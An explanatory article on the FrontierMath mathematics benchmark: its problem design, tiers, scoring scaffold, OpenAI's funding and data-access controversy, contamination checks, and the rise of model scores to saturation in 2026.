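# The FrontierMath benchmark of research-level mathematics

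## How the problems are written and graded

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. It contains several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, each with a definite answer that a computer program can check. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies the progress of AI, announced it in November 2024 and has run it since, with funding from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the first release. The easiest problems are at the level of a strong undergraduate, and the hardest can take a specialist weeks.

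Epoch AI built FrontierMath because older tests were saturated, meaning that the best models all scored too high for the tests to separate them. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath*, the benchmark's announcement, that top models already scored above 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a set of high-school contest problems. They also tried six leading models on FrontierMath, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each solved less than 2% of the problems.

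The other worry was leakage. Models are trained on text from the internet, so a contest problem that has been online with its solution for years is probably in the training data. A model can then recall the answer instead of working it out, and its score overstates its ability. *MathArena* (2025), a study of how models do on uncontaminated competitions, found evidence of such contamination for the 2024 AIME, an American high-school contest with integer answers, and cited earlier evidence for GSM8K. New problems avoid this for as long as they stay private.

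### From the author to the answer key

Mathematicians write new problems for FrontierMath, which must not have appeared in print or be light rewordings of problems that have. The problems are kept secret from the start. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss problems by email or put them into Overleaf or Colab, online services that mathematicians commonly use to write papers and run code. A commenter there, citing Epoch AI's job advertisements, put the pay at $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality.

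According to *FrontierMath*, a systems-analysis.ru reference article that summarises the benchmark's technical paper, a problem's author submits a formal statement, the expected answer, a detailed solution, difficulty estimates and, where the answer needs one, a checking program. The detailed solution lets a second mathematician confirm that the answer is right, and plays no part in scoring a model.

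The answer has to be a single exact object, often an integer, but it may also be a matrix or a symbolic expression written in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Besiroglu and colleagues also require it to be guessproof, with less than a 1% chance that someone could find it without doing the mathematics.

That threshold is easy to meet against blind guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess succeeds once in a thousand tries. It is harder to guard against a solver who computes a few small examples, spots a pattern and extrapolates, so reviewers look for such shortcuts as well as for large answers. They don't catch all of the shortcuts, and problem writers seem to have varied in how seriously they took the rule. In the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong post, one contributor describes guessproofness as a constraint to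 track throughout the writing of a problem, and adds that the mathematician Daniel Litt had admitted to not fully absorbing it. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI had 35 problems reviewed a second time, and the reviewers judged two of them too guessable.

Where the rule against guessable answers holds, even one correct answer in many attempts can count as a real success. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) relies on this when it counts the problems that models solved at least once in dozens of runs. The same method would be meaningless on a multiple-choice test, because with enough runs the models would get every question right by luck.

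Every problem then goes to blind peer review, in which another mathematician checks that the answer is correct, the statement is unambiguous, the checking program works and the difficulty ratings are sensible. Second reviews of a random sample in 2024 suggested that about 1 problem in 20 still contained an error, but this estimate later proved far too low.

The difficulty rating has three parts. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, describes them based on a thread by Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician. "Background" ranges from advanced high-school knowledge to specialised research knowledge. "Creativity" is the estimated number of hours an expert would need to find the central idea, and "execution" is the estimated time to carry it out once found. Mathematicians assign all three ratings by judgement, and nobody has calibrated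 them by timing people on the problems.

A problem can require a lot of background but little creativity. For example, it may need an obscure theorem but very little thought from someone who knows the theorem. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest between human teams and a model. The organisers regarded breadth of knowledge as a huge advantage for the models, so they chose problems that needed less of it in order to compare reasoning.

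### The tiers

Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers. The first three form the base set, and Tier 4 is a separate 2025 expansion. The table gives Epoch AI's published shares for the February 2025 base set and approximate working times from systems-analysis.ru.

| Tier | Level | Share or size | Time for a strong mathematician or specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Advanced undergraduate or hard contest | 20% of the base set | Several hours |
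| 2 | Graduate | 40% of the base set | About a day or longer |
| 3 | Early research | 40% of the base set | Several days |
| 4 | Research | 50 problems at first, now 43 | Several days to several weeks |

In 2025 Epoch AI called Tier 3 "research level". *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI's current description of the benchmark, counts only Tier 4 as research-level mathematics and describes Tier 3, the top of the base set, as exploratory problems that would suit an advanced graduate student. A claim that a model of early 2025 solved "research-level" FrontierMath problems therefore refers to Tier 3.

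The mix of difficulty tiers also changed. Epoch AI had announced that the November 2024 version, with 180 problems, was 25% Tier 1, 50% Tier 2 and 25% Tier 3. By February 2025 the set had grown to 300 problems, with 40% in Tier 3. If the earlier problems kept their ratings, roughly 75 of the 120 added problems were in Tier 3, so the later set was noticeably harder.

The base set (Tiers 1–3) had 300 problems until 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI released v2, a corrected version of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, v2 has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, for a total of 338. Scores on v2 are not directly comparable with scores on the original, v1. Ten of the base-set problems and two of the Tier 4 problems are public, and Epoch AI computes its headline scores on the private ones, 285 in the base set and 41 in Tier 4. One problem therefore changes a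 base-set score by about a third of a percentage point and a Tier 4 score by about 2.4 points, so two models with close Tier 4 scores may differ by only one or two problems.

### How Tier 4 came about

OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and then a harder set, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. By April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini was solving around 20% of the existing questions, and Glazer turned to writing problems that would be hard even for academic mathematicians.

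The method was different this time, because authors now tried to write problems that o4-mini could not solve. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, they were paid $7,500 for each success. They signed a non-disclosure agreement and communicated only through the encrypted messaging app Signal, in case a language model scanned ordinary email and learned the problems. Progress was steady but slow, so Epoch AI called a meeting in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025.

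About 30 mathematicians came to the symposium. Epoch AI had asked each of them to bring a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research, and to strengthen it there with colleagues in neighbouring fields. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists five judges, one each in topology, analysis, number theory, combinatorics and algebraic geometry. They were to assess the weekend's problems together with those already written, and pick the best one based on originality, depth and how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI.

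The participants worked in groups of six and found the model harder to beat than they had expected. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia and one of the judges, gave o4-mini a question that he thought experts would recognise as an open problem suitable for a doctoral student. Ono said it spent two minutes on the relevant literature, worked through a simplified version of the question, and reached the correct answer after about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend the group had ten problems that the model could not solve, so most of the 50 in the finished set must have come from the months of work around the meeting.

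The low early scores on Tier 4 are partly a result of these terms. Authors earned the reward only if o4-mini failed, so the set was bound to look very hard for o4-mini and similar models. Models also vary from run to run, so o4-mini would probably have solved some of the accepted problems on another try. The problems are still hard for people, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* estimates that they can take experts weeks.

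### The scaffold and the scoring rule

A language model on its own only produces text, so Epoch AI tests it with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, a budget and a way to submit an answer. Epoch AI publishes the full prompt, so readers can see the test conditions in detail.

The model receives the problem and the type of object the answer should be. It may reason in writing until its budget runs out, and it may run Python code with the standard library and eight mathematical packages, including SymPy and tools for finite fields and graphs. Each run can last at most 30 seconds. Nothing carries over between runs, so the model has to redefine its variables each time, and it sees only what its code prints. The model cannot search the web, although Epoch AI considers search legitimate because the problems are not online and looking up papers is part of mathematics.

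The model answers by submitting a Python function named `answer()`, which takes no input, prints nothing and returns the answer. It too must finish within 30 seconds, so a model can submit a formula or a short computation instead of a written-out number, but not a search that would exceed the time limit.

The budget is counted in tokens, the units of text (roughly a short word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. Input and output both count. At 660,000 tokens, the scaffold forces the model to submit an answer in its next message. At 1,000,000, the conversation ends even if the model hasn't answered. Both limits date from November 2025, when Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold.

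Each correct final answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. The score is the share of problems answered correctly. The prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning before it submits an answer, but the explanation does not affect the score.

### One problem from start to finish

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* contains five public problems with full solutions, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The easiest concerns the equation

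x³y + y³z + z³x = 0.

The task is to count its solutions in a finite number system with 5¹⁸ elements, about 3.8 trillion, in which one can still add, subtract, multiply and divide. A solution is a triple (x, y, z), not all zero, and two triples count as the same solution if one is a constant multiple of the other.

Trying everything is out of the question. Even after setting z = 1 to take care of the scaling, a program would have to test 5³⁶ pairs (x, y), a number with 26 digits. The way in is a theorem from the body of results known as the Weil conjectures. For a smooth curve of this type there are six complex numbers α₁, …, α₆, each of absolute value √5, such that for every n the number of solutions in the system with 5ⁿ elements is

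N(n) = 5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + α₂ⁿ + … + α₆ⁿ).

The six numbers do not depend on n, so a solver can determine them from small systems, where counting is easy, and then set n = 18.

A short program finds 6, 26 and 126 solutions in the systems with 5, 25 and 125 elements. These counts are exactly 5ⁿ + 1, so the sum in brackets must be zero for n = 1, 2 and 3. Because the six numbers come in conjugate pairs, those three zeros are enough to determine them: they are the six complex solutions of α⁶ = −125. From there the rest is arithmetic. Each α¹⁸ equals (−125)³, which is −5⁹, so the bracket comes to −6·5⁹ and the count is

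5¹⁸ + 6·5⁹ + 1 = 3,814,708,984,376.

A 13-digit answer is too long to guess by luck. Extrapolating from small cases also fails. The counts for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 26 and 126, which suggest the formula 5ⁿ + 1. The formula holds for n = 4 and n = 5 but fails at n = 6, where a naive search already has to go through 244 million pairs. A model that relied on it would miss the true count by 11,718,750.

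Each of the six numbers has absolute value √5, so the count can differ from 5¹⁸ + 1 by at most 6·5⁹, and the correct answer is the largest value in that range. Someone who knew that well-studied curves often reach this limit might guess that value and be right without finding the six numbers. That is probably tolerable in a problem that Epoch AI rates as low in difficulty, but it shows that a problem can have an answer with many digits and still be guessable.

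The model submits a function that returns `5**18 + 6*5**9 + 1`, and the grader runs it and checks whether the result equals the stored integer. For problems with several valid answers, the problem's author supplies a program that tests whether the submitted object has the required properties.

Such a check costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, so Epoch AI can run each new model over hundreds of problems and repeat the run if needed. Much of mathematics consists of proving general statements, but the format excludes most proof questions because a proof has no value that a program could compare with a stored one. The restriction also affects which subjects appear. Number theory and combinatorics, where hard questions often end in an exact number, made up about 34% of the subject tags in the version that the technical paper analysed, according to systems-analysis.ru.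 *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, whose author has helped select problems for contests with numerical answers, says that creative problems in that format are surprisingly hard to come up with, though it grants that FrontierMath's creators worked hard at it.

Problem writers can partly make up for the lack of proof grading by asking for a number that seems to require a theorem. One of the five public problems asks for a polynomial p of degree 19 such that the curve p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. A few more conditions fix the scaling, and the answer is p(19), which has 25 digits. Most of the published solution is a proof that only the Chebyshev polynomials can work. The grader checks only the 25 digits, so a model that tries the Chebyshev polynomial because it is familiar gets the same credit as one that proves there is no alternative.

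## OpenAI's funding and its access to the problems

Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems to FrontierMath, and kept them off email and Overleaf, did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work or that it would receive most of the solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding about six weeks after the benchmark's launch, and OpenAI's access to the data a month after that. People then argued over whether Epoch AI had been honest with its contributors and how much to trust the FrontierMath scores of OpenAI's models.

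### How the arrangement came out

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former head of GitHub, funded a pilot of the benchmark. For the full version, Epoch AI approached several possible funders and chose OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and, according to Epoch AI, also provided technical expertise. The contract barred Epoch AI from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before launching FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not get it in time, so it launched the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI. OpenAI gave permission after the launch, before it announced o3.

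OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024, with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI acknowledged its connection to OpenAI the same day, in a footnote to a revised version of the technical paper. In the footnote, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark" but did not say who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch AI confirmed OpenAI's access only in January 2025, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, dates the disclosure of both the funding and the access to 20 December.

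In January 2025 a contractor posting as "meemi" complained on LessWrong that Epoch AI had not told contributors about OpenAI's involvement, even after the footnote. According to the post, most contributors had believed that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments and confirmed that OpenAI had a large part of the dataset.

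The press covered the story within days. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about training when Fortune published the article. Epoch AI published a fuller clarification the same month.

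### What Epoch AI could have told contributors

In the apology, Besiroglu wrote that the contract specifically prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. According to the later clarification, however, the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

Both can be true if the contract required Epoch AI to keep OpenAI's identity secret, but not the fact that it had industry funding. In that case, the contract only partly explains why Epoch AI did not disclose the funding. Besiroglu said that Epoch AI had told some mathematicians, but not systematically, that it had funding from an AI lab, which it did not name. By Epoch AI's own account, nothing in the contract prevented it from telling all of them this.

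Telling contributors that the sponsor was "an AI company" might not have been enough. They could have asked what the company would get, but might not have guessed that it would own the problems. Some critics on LessWrong thought that contributors worried about AI risk had meant to help outsiders notice dangerous progress, but had instead given a developer a tool for making faster progress. Others did not object to the funding or even the access, only to the concealment.

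Epoch AI conceded most of this. Besiroglu wrote that it should have made transparency towards contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. Epoch AI promised to contact the mathematicians individually and to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. The promise could help people who wrote problems for Tier 4 after January 2025, when the arrangement was public, but it did little for the mathematicians who wrote the base set, because OpenAI already owned their problems.

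### Who owns the problems and who sees them

OpenAI owns all 300 commissioned problems, including the ones whose solutions it doesn't have. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore don't have the same access.

The exception is the held-out set, and Epoch AI's first description of it was misleading. In his apology, Besiroglu referred to a hold-out set, unseen by OpenAI, "that enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But the set was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Glazer wrote at about the same time as the apology that Epoch AI was still developing it and could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the set, though he believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately. The clarification then described a set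 of 50 problems, still being finalised, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives exact figures for OpenAI's access to v1. OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI held out the other 53 solutions, slightly more than the 50 first announced. Of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28, and Epoch AI held out both for the other 20.

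Withholding a problem's statement, as in the Tier 4 arrangement, gives much better protection than withholding only its solution. A company that has the statement can pay a mathematician to solve the problem, or run its own model on it many times and treat the most common answer as probably correct.

Even the 20 Tier 4 problems are not seen only by Epoch AI, because testing a closed model means sending the problems to the developer's servers. For example, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 through the ChatGPT website. To obtain the problems, OpenAI would have had to pick them out of its user traffic, which would be a serious breach of trust, and it still wouldn't have had the solutions. Epoch AI can avoid this risk when a model's weights are public. It tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, an independent hosting company, citing data security.

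These figures no longer describe the current benchmark exactly, since v2 has fewer problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses in one sentence that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. It refers readers to a separate conflict-of-interest statement for details.

### Whether OpenAI trained on the problems

The most damaging possibility is that OpenAI trained a model on the problems. FrontierMath's format would make this easy. *First Proof* (2026), a paper on testing AI with research mathematics, points out that problems with automatically checkable answers also suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method needs only a problem's statement and answer, so OpenAI could have used it on 237 of the base-set problems without looking at the written solutions.

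Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train on the materials. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of how companies use AI evaluations, treats the lack of a written commitment as one reason the deal was untrustworthy. Commenters on LessWrong had also told Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing, and one offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse.

A written promise would have been better, mainly because breaking it would carry a clearer legal risk. But outsiders would still have no obvious way to check what went into a model's training data, a harder problem that one of the contributors raised in the same discussion. Developers can also train on a test by accident if a copy ends up in a large collection of text that nobody has searched carefully.

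Besiroglu also argued that AI labs benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests, because they can't use a contaminated test to tell whether their models are improving. This gives OpenAI's researchers a good reason to keep the problems out of training, but it is a weaker reason to trust the company as a whole, because OpenAI also used the o3 score in its marketing.

Held-out problems, which OpenAI doesn't have, offer a more direct check. A model that learned answers in training should do better on the problems OpenAI has than on equally hard held-out ones. Epoch AI has published this comparison for at least three OpenAI models, all on v1. The table gives the results, with Tier 4 percentages converted to counts where necessary.

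| Model and problem set | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in at least one of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, and five of them were held out from OpenAI. This result would not be unusual if OpenAI's access made no difference and the held-out problems were as hard as the others. In that case, the expected number of held-out problems among the eight would be 3.3, and there would be about an 18% chance of five or more.

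This result makes wholesale memorisation very unlikely. A model that had learned the 28 available answers should have solved most of those problems, and GPT-5 Pro solved three. But eight successes in total are far too few to rule out a small benefit from access. If access had helped the model with one problem, it would have solved two of the 28 without that help, and nobody could detect the difference from these numbers.

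GPT-5.2 Pro did much better on the 20 held-out problems, solving half of them, than on the 28 available ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there is "no evidence of over-fitting", which is fair. But if the two groups were equally hard, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the held-out problems are probably easier. In that case the comparison is less reassuring, because the greater difficulty of the available problems could hide a modest advantage on them.

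GPT-5.4 Pro shows the same pattern on Tier 4, but this is weaker evidence than a fresh test would provide, because successive models solve many of the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that any earlier model had solved.

On the base set, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten percentage points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out problems. Epoch AI reports that neither of the model's gaps is statistically significant. But the base set has only 53 held-out problems, and by a rough calculation the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point advantage on those problems to a 25-point advantage on the others. A difference in difficulty could also explain the gap. Epoch AI was still finalising the held-out set in January 2025, so it may have drawn on the problems added that winter, which were harder on average.

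Other companies' models would make a useful control. Google, for example, has no access to any of the private problems, so any difference in its models' scores between the two groups should reflect only a difference in difficulty. If OpenAI's lead over Google were clearly larger on the problems OpenAI has, that would be evidence of contamination. Epoch AI's announcements of these results give separate scores for the two groups only for OpenAI's models.

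### Using the problems without training on them

OpenAI could keep its promise not to train on the problems and still gain from having them. It might train ten versions of a model, run each on FrontierMath and develop the best one further. The benchmark would then have influenced which model OpenAI built. Competitors could not do this because they see only the scores that Epoch AI occasionally publishes.

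A commenter on *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle*, another LessWrong post, suggested more specifically that OpenAI might use FrontierMath to validate a process reward model. Such a model grades the individual steps of an argument, and developers can use it to train another model. Someone else doubted that the access mattered much, because OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write problems for it without losing much time.

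Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote in response that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The timing makes this plausible for o3, which OpenAI announced six weeks after the benchmark's launch. But the statement covers only those two models, and OpenAI has had the problems throughout the development of every model since.

The held-out comparisons provide very little evidence about this kind of use. Picking the version that does best on FrontierMath mostly selects for mathematical ability, so that version will also do better on problems OpenAI has never seen. For the same reason, steering distorts the scores much less than training on the answers would. The stronger objections are that steering gives one company an advantage over the others and turns a benchmark into a means of speeding up AI development, which some contributors would not have wanted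 to help with.

### Payments from xAI and others

Like OpenAI, Elon Musk's AI company xAI has paid Epoch AI. It paid for the July 2025 evaluation of its model Grok 4 and provided computing credits. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement, kept full editorial independence and publishes all results regardless of performance.

The result did not favour xAI, which had paid for the test. Epoch AI published a Tier 4 score of 2%, or one problem out of 48. Network errors and timeouts affected eight of the problems, and under the rules for that run Epoch AI generally marked such cases as wrong. OpenAI, by contrast, had paid for the benchmark itself and received most of its contents.

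Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its corporate clients by project. It lists OpenAI for the development of FrontierMath and, in 2026, for an audit of its data and work on a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate collection. It lists Google DeepMind for model evaluations in 2025 and for a 2026 test of its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave $70,000 in March 2025 to improve the benchmark. Epoch AI gives amounts for its larger donations but not for its corporate contracts, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from OpenAI.

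## Scores from November 2024 to saturation in 2026

The best FrontierMath score was under 2% in November 2024 and almost 98% in September 2026. The two scores are for different problems, the first for an early form of the base set and the second for the corrected Tier 4. But scores also rose steeply on each set separately. On v1, the record for Tiers 1–3 reached 50% within 16 months of the launch, and the record for Tier 4 rose from about 6% to 48% in ten months.

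| Date | Model | Tiers | Version | Score | Who ran the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov 2024 | Six leading models | 1–3 | v1 | under 2% each | Epoch AI |
| Dec 2024 | o3, before release | 1–3 | v1 | about 25% | OpenAI |
| Jan 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 1–3 | v1 | 32% | OpenAI |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 1–3 | v1 | 11% | Epoch AI |
| Apr 2025 | o3, as released | 1–3 | v1 | about 10% | Epoch AI |
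| Jul 2025 | o4-mini | 4 | v1 | about 6% | Epoch AI |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 1–3 | v1 | 25% | Epoch AI |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5, larger token budget | 1–3 | v1 | 29% | Epoch AI |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 4 | v1 | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1–3 | v1 | 38% | Epoch AI |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | v1 | 19% | Epoch AI |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 1–3 | v1 | about 40% | published by OpenAI |
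| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | v1 | 31% | Epoch AI |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | v1 | 50% | Epoch AI |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | v1 | 38% | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician (Google) | 4 | v1 | 48% | Epoch AI |
| By Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 4 | v2 | about 88% | published by OpenAI |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | v2 | 98% | published by OpenAI |

### Why one model can have two scores

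When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, it reported that the model, at its high reasoning setting and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt. OpenAI called the figure provisional. Epoch AI's own test gave 11%.

Epoch AI suggests three possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, given the model more computation per problem, or tested it on the 180 problems from November 2024 instead of the 290 private ones from February 2025.

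The newer set's larger share of Tier 3 problems (40% against 25%) explains only about one point of the 21-point gap. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 28% of the Tier 3 problems, so to score 32% overall it must have solved about a third of the rest. At the same rates, it would have scored about 31% on the newer mix of tiers. The added problems may have been harder than older ones in the same tier, but I expect most of the gap comes from the scaffold and computing power.

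Access to Python can't be the whole explanation, since Epoch AI's scaffold also provides it, but it does make a large difference. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, o3-mini reached only 20% with eight tries at each problem, apparently without Python.

The o3 model itself also changed between the two tests. OpenAI announced its 25% in December 2024, four months before releasing o3. Epoch AI then tested the released version and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* treated the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinise benchmark claims. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness. BusinessGhana pointed out that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's. However, people remembered the 25%, which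 came from a system that the public could not use.

On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token budget in its own FrontierMath tests from 100,000 to 1,000,000 because models were running out more and more often. It reran only some recent strong models, so the scores of many older ones still reflect the smaller budget.

GPT-5's score rose modestly, from 25% with the old token budget to 29% with one ten times as large. It had exceeded the old budget on 3% of the problems, so solving all of those would explain only about three of the four points. The rest may be luck, or GPT-5 may work differently when told in the prompt that it has a larger budget.

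Technical failures can also lower a score. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro, ten of the 290 base-set problems and three of the 48 in Tier 4 failed to complete after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. If the model had solved those ten base-set problems at its usual rate, its score would have been a little over one point higher.

### How precise the scores are

Even under identical conditions, a score depends on which problems happen to be in the set. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if mathematicians wrote a new set of similar problems. For a model that solves a share p of n problems, it is

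√(p(1 − p)/n).

Gemini 3 Pro solved 38% of 290 base-set problems, with a standard error of √(0.38 × 0.62/290) ≈ 0.029, or about 3 percentage points. On Tier 4 it solved 19% of 48 problems, with a standard error of √(0.19 × 0.81/48) ≈ 0.057, or about 6 points. A common way to express this uncertainty is a range of two standard errors on either side of the score, which is 32% to 44% on the base set and about 8% to 30% on Tier 4.

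A small lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. For example, Epoch AI scored o3-mini at 11% and o3 at about 10%, each with a standard error of almost two points, yet Candid.Technology wrote in April 2025 that o3-mini had outperformed o3.

In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI announced a new record of 13% but said the lead was not statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro led by 2 percentage points, and its score had a standard error of about 5 points.

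The formula overstates the noise in such a comparison because both models attempted the same problems. A fairer method counts only the problems that exactly one model solved. Even then, a one-problem lead is no evidence of a difference, because one model must lead by at least one whenever the number of such problems is odd.

GPT-5 Pro's results also varied between runs. Epoch AI tested it once through the ChatGPT website, where it could search the web, and once on the usual scaffold, where it could not. It solved six problems each time, but only four were the same in both runs.

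### Tier 4 from 6% to 48%

When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, o4-mini had the best score, 6.3%, or three of 48 problems. Most leading models solved none, according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, reports that models had solved only three problems in all runs up to the launch, and that these solutions relied on correct assumptions the models had not adequately justified.

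Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to 19% in November, and GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31% in January 2026 by solving 15 problems. Epoch AI entered the problems for GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because the model kept timing out on the usual scaffold.

During the evaluation, Epoch AI found faults in two problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the models' existing answers. The other had an error in its statement, which Epoch AI corrected before rerunning the problem on every model that had scored over 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 received credit for both problems, while GPT-5 Pro and two other settings of GPT-5.2 received credit for one. Two problems are worth about four points on Tier 4, twice the margin by which GPT-5 Pro had taken the record in October.

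GPT-5.2 Pro's lead is harder to attribute to luck, because it solved most of the problems that earlier models had solved and four that none had. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in Epoch AI's evaluation, solving 18 problems. The ordinary GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, also reached 38% when Epoch AI ran it ten times and counted every problem it solved at least once.

The next record came from a new scaffold built around an existing type of model. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google system in which one AI agent coordinates others that search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review each other's work. Many of these agents run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 19% on Tier 4 by itself. The full system solved 23 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48%.

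In this test, Epoch AI's staff typed the problems into the system and collected the answers, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress. Epoch AI's usual limits did not apply. The system used its own tools and could spend up to 48 hours on a problem, with no cap on tokens. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it probably cost more to run than earlier entrants, so its 48% and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% are not directly comparable. The increase from 19% to 48% shows how much of a model's ability a single run on a standard scaffold can miss.

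The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved and missed two that others had. The number of problems solved by at least one AI system therefore rose from 22 to 25 of the 48; in October 2025 it had been nine.

### Saturation

The highest Tier 4 scores on v2, the corrected version of June 2026, are far above those on v1. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 97.6% for Astra. Each figure is the model's best score at any reasoning setting.

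On the 41 private problems, a score of 87.8% means 36 correct answers and 97.6% means 40. 量子位 gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, or 37 correct, so the two sources differ by one problem. OpenAI published Astra's score but probably needed Epoch AI's help to produce it, because on v1 the company did not have the held-out problems and could not have scored all 41 alone.

By 12 September 2026, Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the problem and said that earlier models had found numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Astra's 97.6% score means that it missed one Tier 4 problem, which some other model or run had solved. According to 量子位, Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated.

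The scores support that judgement. If the one problem Astra missed was among the five that Claude Fable 5 missed in OpenAI's table, the two models' results differ on only four problems, all of which Astra solved. If the models were equally good, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that the same model solved all four. If Astra instead missed a problem that Fable solved, the evidence for a difference is weaker still. So Tier 4 can't reliably separate the top two models in the table, and no later model can beat Astra by more than one problem.

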